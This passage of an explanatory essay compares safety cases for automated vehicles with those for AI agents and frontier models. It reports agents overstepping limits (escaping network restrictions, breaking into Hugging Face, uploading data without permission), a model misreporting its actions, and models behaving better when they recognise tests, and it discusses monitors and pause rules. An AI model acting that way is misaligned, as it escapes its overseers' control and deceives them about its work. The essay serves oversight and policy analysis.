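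A minister who answers to Parliament, not the manufacturer, is responsible for the criterion. But the Act does not require the principles to contain numbers. A principle such as "vehicles should protect vulnerable road users" would leave manufacturers to set the thresholds, much as the UN regulation does. A principle that specified the driver's reaction time, or how much extra risk any group of road users may bear, would give reviewers something to check. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

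The Act also makes it a crime for the company responsible for a vehicle to withhold safety information or give false safety information. This is important wherever regulators rely on safety cases, because a regulator can't judge a hazard the developer has deliberately left out. Making this a crime doesn't help with hazards the developer never noticed.

### The European Union's mixture

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Because automated driving systems are so complex, the regulation supplements its tests and performance requirements with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

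The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, and the manufacturer needs a separate certificate for its safety management system. The regulation also has a section on the competence of the people who do this work.

Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the 2022 text gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is just as free of unreasonable risk. The indicative figure is useful because a manufacturer who proposes one death per million hours has to explain why ten times the risk is acceptable.

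No manufacturer could confirm that figure by driving before launch. The zero-failure test would require about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a thousand cars running 12 hours a day nearly seven years. The figure is therefore more useful for judging adequacy than for testing satisfaction, and the authority has to rely on indirect evidence that the car meets it.

The European Commission has issued guidance in three interpretation documents, the latest of which covers the operating domain and the tests that authorities carry out (European Commission, 2025). According to kvynlim's personal website, *EU ADS Type Approval*, a 2026 amendment made it easier to approve vehicles in larger numbers, but only for automated valet parking. Car parks are a good place to start because speeds are low and the operating domain is small enough to describe well.

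### Prescribed tests or goals

Prescribed tests are easier to check than safety cases. Any competent laboratory can repeat one, every manufacturer faces the same threshold, and nobody has to judge a long argument. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of the car at no more than 5 km/h when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h.

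A test like this can also easily be inadequate. The rule does not cover a child who runs out from behind a van at 10 km/h, because the child is both hidden and moving too fast. The omission is defensible on motorways, where pedestrians are not supposed to be, but if a regulator copied the rule for town streets, a car could pass every test and still be dangerous around children.

Manufacturers also design for the tests they face. In 2012, IIHS, the American insurers' safety institute, began rating cars on a crash in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016, it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there too, although no manufacturer had cheated on the driver's-side test.

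Goal-based rules avoid this problem by making the manufacturer responsible for everything in the operating domain, including anything the regulator overlooked. They can also last longer than prescriptive rules. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) recommended a safety case for low-speed automated vehicles instead of prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method for assuring its safety.

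But a goal such as "no unreasonable risk" leaves the authority that reads the safety case with the difficult work of judging whether the goal is met. An authority without enough specialists may accept a confidently worded argument that it does not fully understand. Two authorities may also reach opposite conclusions about the same car, and a manufacturer can reasonably complain that it did not know in advance what would satisfy them.

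Regulators can combine prescribed tests with a safety case so that each covers the other's weakness. They could prescribe tests for well-understood dangers and vary details such as a pedestrian's speed and the lighting, so that manufacturers can't prepare for a single version. The car would have to pass these tests, and the manufacturer would also have to submit a safety case with its own thresholds and the reasons for them. The authority could reject the safety case even if the car had passed every test.

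For the example car, the regulator might set a limit of 1 contact in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians who give at least 2.5 seconds of warning. A car that hit 200 of the 970,000 people in that group would fail, however persuasive its safety case. A car that hit 97 would pass, but its manufacturer would still have to explain the 300 people it hit who gave less warning.

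## Safety cases for AI agents and frontier models

A regulator can set a limit on contacts with pedestrians because people know roughly what cars do and how they cause injuries. People know much less about AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running code, browsing the web and operating other software with little supervision. Developers are starting to write safety cases for agents and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

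### How an agent differs from a car

Aurora can list the states and speed limits its trucks drive in. A general-purpose agent may fix software for one customer and search medical records for another, so its developer can't list the situations it will meet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", and a general-purpose model has no single context. A business that uses the model can supply one. If it lets the agent do nothing except issue refunds of up to £50, the operating domain is about as clear as the delivery robot's footpaths. The developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses, so it has to argue that the model is safe in all their uses or specify which uses the safety case covers.

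The harms are also less well catalogued. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists others, such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, as areas for research. A model with "High" capability in a tracked category must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Only a model at the higher "Critical" level must also have them during development.

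In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model at the High level could do this before deployment without breaching the requirement above. By August, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

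There is little accident history to learn from. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour on 16 September 2026, but warned that they did not show how often such behaviour happens. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That count is hard to interpret without the number of tasks performed, since 80 incidents would be a very low rate over a billion tasks but an alarming one over 10,000.

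Unlike brakes, an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 2,500 real tasks, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, its rate across all tests is only 1 in 12,500, which is within the limit. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, however many are run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour.

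### What developers and researchers propose to state

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI wants developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

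Some of OpenAI's training guidelines are easy to check from inside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An inspector could test the automatic pause by raising an alert and waiting. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested and to set "blocking thresholds". Neither article specifies the time limit or the thresholds. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so a developer could follow all of them without showing that the finished agent is safe to release.

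An incident eight days earlier shows why the time limit matters. An agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had designed its monitoring to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The alert therefore seems to have met its target, but that target didn't limit how long the agent could keep running. Even under the new guideline, somebody could acknowledge the alert and let the run continue.

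Anthropic publishes risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version of the policy, in effect since July, covers what the reports should contain, what Anthropic may redact and how outsiders review them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models pose a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

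The academic proposals start from similar claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the claim that a system is "safe enough" to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. In the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible supporting arguments into four types: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that the model is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Also in 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues developed a template for applying the first type of argument to cyberattacks. It starts from ways a model could cause harm, derives test tasks from each, and uses the results to argue that the model lacks the necessary capability.

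| Proposal | Top-level claim | Threshold | Could an outsider tell whether it was met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training guidelines | In effect, that the training run is safe to continue | Blocking thresholds and a time limit for alerts, for the developer to set | Only with access to the values and the records |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Capability levels described in words | Only by accepting someone's judgement of "sufficiently" |
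| Anthropic, February 2026 risk report | Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low | "Very low" | Only by judgement, preferably with unpublished evidence |
| *Safety cases for frontier AI* | The system is safe enough | Unacceptable risk, for someone else to define | No, because it describes a method and not a particular system |
| Goemans and colleagues | The model lacks the capability to pose unacceptable cyber risk | A level of performance on test tasks | Largely, if the developer publishes the tasks, the pass mark and the results |

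The argument in the last row is the easiest to check, but it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A safety case for such a model has to rely more on how the model uses its capabilities and on the safeguards around it.

### Turning "stays within its authorised scope" into a requirement

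In one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed, a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. It had no permission to do this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Most people would agree that the model exceeded its scope, but a developer who promises only that its agent "stays within its authorised scope" leaves four questions open. The answers below are illustrative, for an agent that works on a company's software.

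| Question | Possible answer | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises? | The company's administrator, in a written list of permissions that users can narrow but not widen | The agent treats an impatient user, or text on a web page, as permission |
| Which actions count? | Any attempt to use a file, account or service that is not on the list, even if something blocks it | Failed and harmless attempts disappear from the count |
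| What rate is tolerable? | 1 in 10,000 tasks | Any result could pass |
| Over which tasks? | Software tasks in which the permitted way to finish is blocked | Thousands of easy tasks hide the dangerous ones |

Put together, they give:

*When the permitted way to finish a software task is blocked, the agent attempts an action outside the administrator's written permissions in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, shown at 95% confidence.*

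The condition about blocked tasks has the same purpose as the 2.5 seconds of warning in the pedestrian requirement. Suppose that 1 task in 100 is blocked, and the agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 100 blocked tasks. Its rate over all tasks is 1 in 10,000, which looks acceptable, but it breaks the rule in 1% of the tasks where it has a reason to.

The unit also matters. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 actions and a task took 200 actions, an agent at the limit would exceed its permissions in about 1 task in 50.

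There is disagreement over whether to count failed attempts. OpenAI's disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions even if they cause no harm. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the training guidelines, wants developers to count an incident as soon as there is intent or an attempt, even if something prevents it or the model strategically gives up. Attempts are the better measure of the agent, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about its behaviour as a successful one. Intent is much harder to count, since testers have to infer it from the model's written reasoning.

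Testing an agent is cheaper than testing a car because a developer can run many tasks at once on ordinary computers. The developer needs 29,956 blocked tasks without a violation if every violation would be detected. If the monitoring software catches only half of them, the developer needs about 60,000 tasks without a detected violation. If the share it catches is unknown, the developer can't calculate how many tasks are needed. The agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that no violation occurred, because an agent that exceeds its permissions may also fail to mention it.

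An agent could also meet this requirement and still be unsafe or useless. If its permissions include deleting files, it may delete the wrong ones. It could ask for extra permissions so often that the administrator approves them without reading, so that almost anything it does is authorised. Or it could be safe but useless because it gives up whenever it meets an obstacle. The developer would need further requirements on mistakes within the permissions, how often the agent asks for more, and how many tasks it finishes.

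### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when this could be unsafe.

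The model had also improved at finishing difficult work. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This difficulty supports testing the agent on blocked tasks, where the two aims conflict.

Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and communication. OpenAI confirmed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. The published accounts identify the two problems and describe the behaviour, but they do not define scope, describe the test tasks, or give the model's violation rate or the rate OpenAI would have accepted.

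The decision is good evidence that OpenAI has some criterion and will apply it even to its own disadvantage. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, meets the same criterion. The criterion may also be relative, since Jain compared the new model with the old one. If so, a bad predecessor would make it easy to meet.

Mint reports that, in simulated tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on). If OpenAI's rule had been "no worse than earlier models" on this test, GPT-6 Astra would have failed it. But a comparison alone can't show whether any of these models meets a limit such as 1 in 10,000 tasks.

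### What outside reviewers disputed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is based on an unredacted report about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine people's work or oversight. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places.

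METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably.

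Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which might matter much less than the size of the sample. Suppose 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot replace them. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of all employees would disagree. If one of the 16 never answered, that figure rises to about 18%, but if 300 employees were surveyed and all gave the same answer, it would fall to about 1%. A larger sample would not help, however, if employees misjudge what the model can do.

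METR also questioned the adequacy of Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on full automation, because AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. If a model does 80% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, a project takes about a fifth of the time.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In defeater terminology, its objections undercut the argument but do not rebut the claim. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the expected changes and still finds the conclusion inadequately supported. Both reviews mainly judge the evidence and reasoning. METR's summary of its findings does not propose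 a number for "very low" or discuss whether a very low risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced an arrangement under which four outside organisations work inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months to examine four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is easier to check than "the risk is very low", because a single confirmed attempt would refute it. Another is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This claim needs to specify a detection rate, because no monitor detects everything.

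Of the four, Transluce comes closest to reviewing a safety case. OpenAI will give it safety case documentation and ask it to assess the quality and coverage of tests of the models' behaviour. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a second stage planned for early 2027 would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That information might finally let an outsider examine the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

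The publication terms vary. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Critics, including three former OpenAI safety researchers, say the access falls well short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. thezvi adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission, because a veto provides little protection if managers never feel able to use it.

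### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their safeguards and use third parties. As signed, the Act lets developers set their own thresholds and does not require an independent audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its document for this law and the EU's AI Act.

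A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. This gives the published text some legal force, but also gives the developer a reason to keep it vague. A company that promises at most 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks could be penalised for reaching 2, while it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to "manage scope risks appropriately".

If an audit law only let auditors check compliance with the developer's framework, a company with weak requirements could pass easily. To judge whether those requirements are adequate, auditors would also need to see the thresholds, the reasons for them and the results of failed tests, and have the right to call a threshold too lax. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and will support state legislation until Congress acts.

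### Whether requirements are premature

Many people in AI think it is too early for precise requirements. Nobody yet knows which behaviours in tests predict serious harm, and developers release new models so often that a threshold could be out of date within months. A badly chosen threshold might also do harm, because developers would train models to meet it and stop looking for other problems.

OpenAI recently proposed that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. It favours basing these thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*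 (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much more capable without passing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

Anthropic has made its Responsible Scaling Policy more flexible. One of the people who developed the idea of such policies recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first ones were meant to say that training a model with certain capabilities is unsafe unless certain protections are in place. A reviewer can check a rule like that if it specifies both the capabilities and the protections. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the basic design principle of the February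 2026 version. Flexibility lets Anthropic correct a bad threshold quickly, but the company could also use it to relax a good one.

The best reply to the argument that requirements are premature is that developers already make these decisions. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against some standard in September, so writing that standard down would have required no new science. The requirement could apply to one model for three months, with a note that the 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the developer can publish a new figure and explain the change. A developer worried about models being trained to the test can keep the test tasks secret and still publish the threshold.

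No test could support a claim that the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is below 1 in a million per year, even though the figure looks precise. Developers could instead name observations that would make them stop. For example, a developer might commit to pausing a training run within ten minutes of any confirmed attempt to disable its monitoring, and to restarting only after an outside reviewer has read the investigation. An inspector could check the logs to see whether the developer had kept this commitment, though nobody could calculate how much it reduced the risk.

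*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that government, academia and civil society should help set the thresholds for how cautious those commitments should be, because the risks fall on everyone. These groups could start with the scope requirement, since deciding whether an agent may upload a customer's files without permission does not depend on understanding superintelligence.
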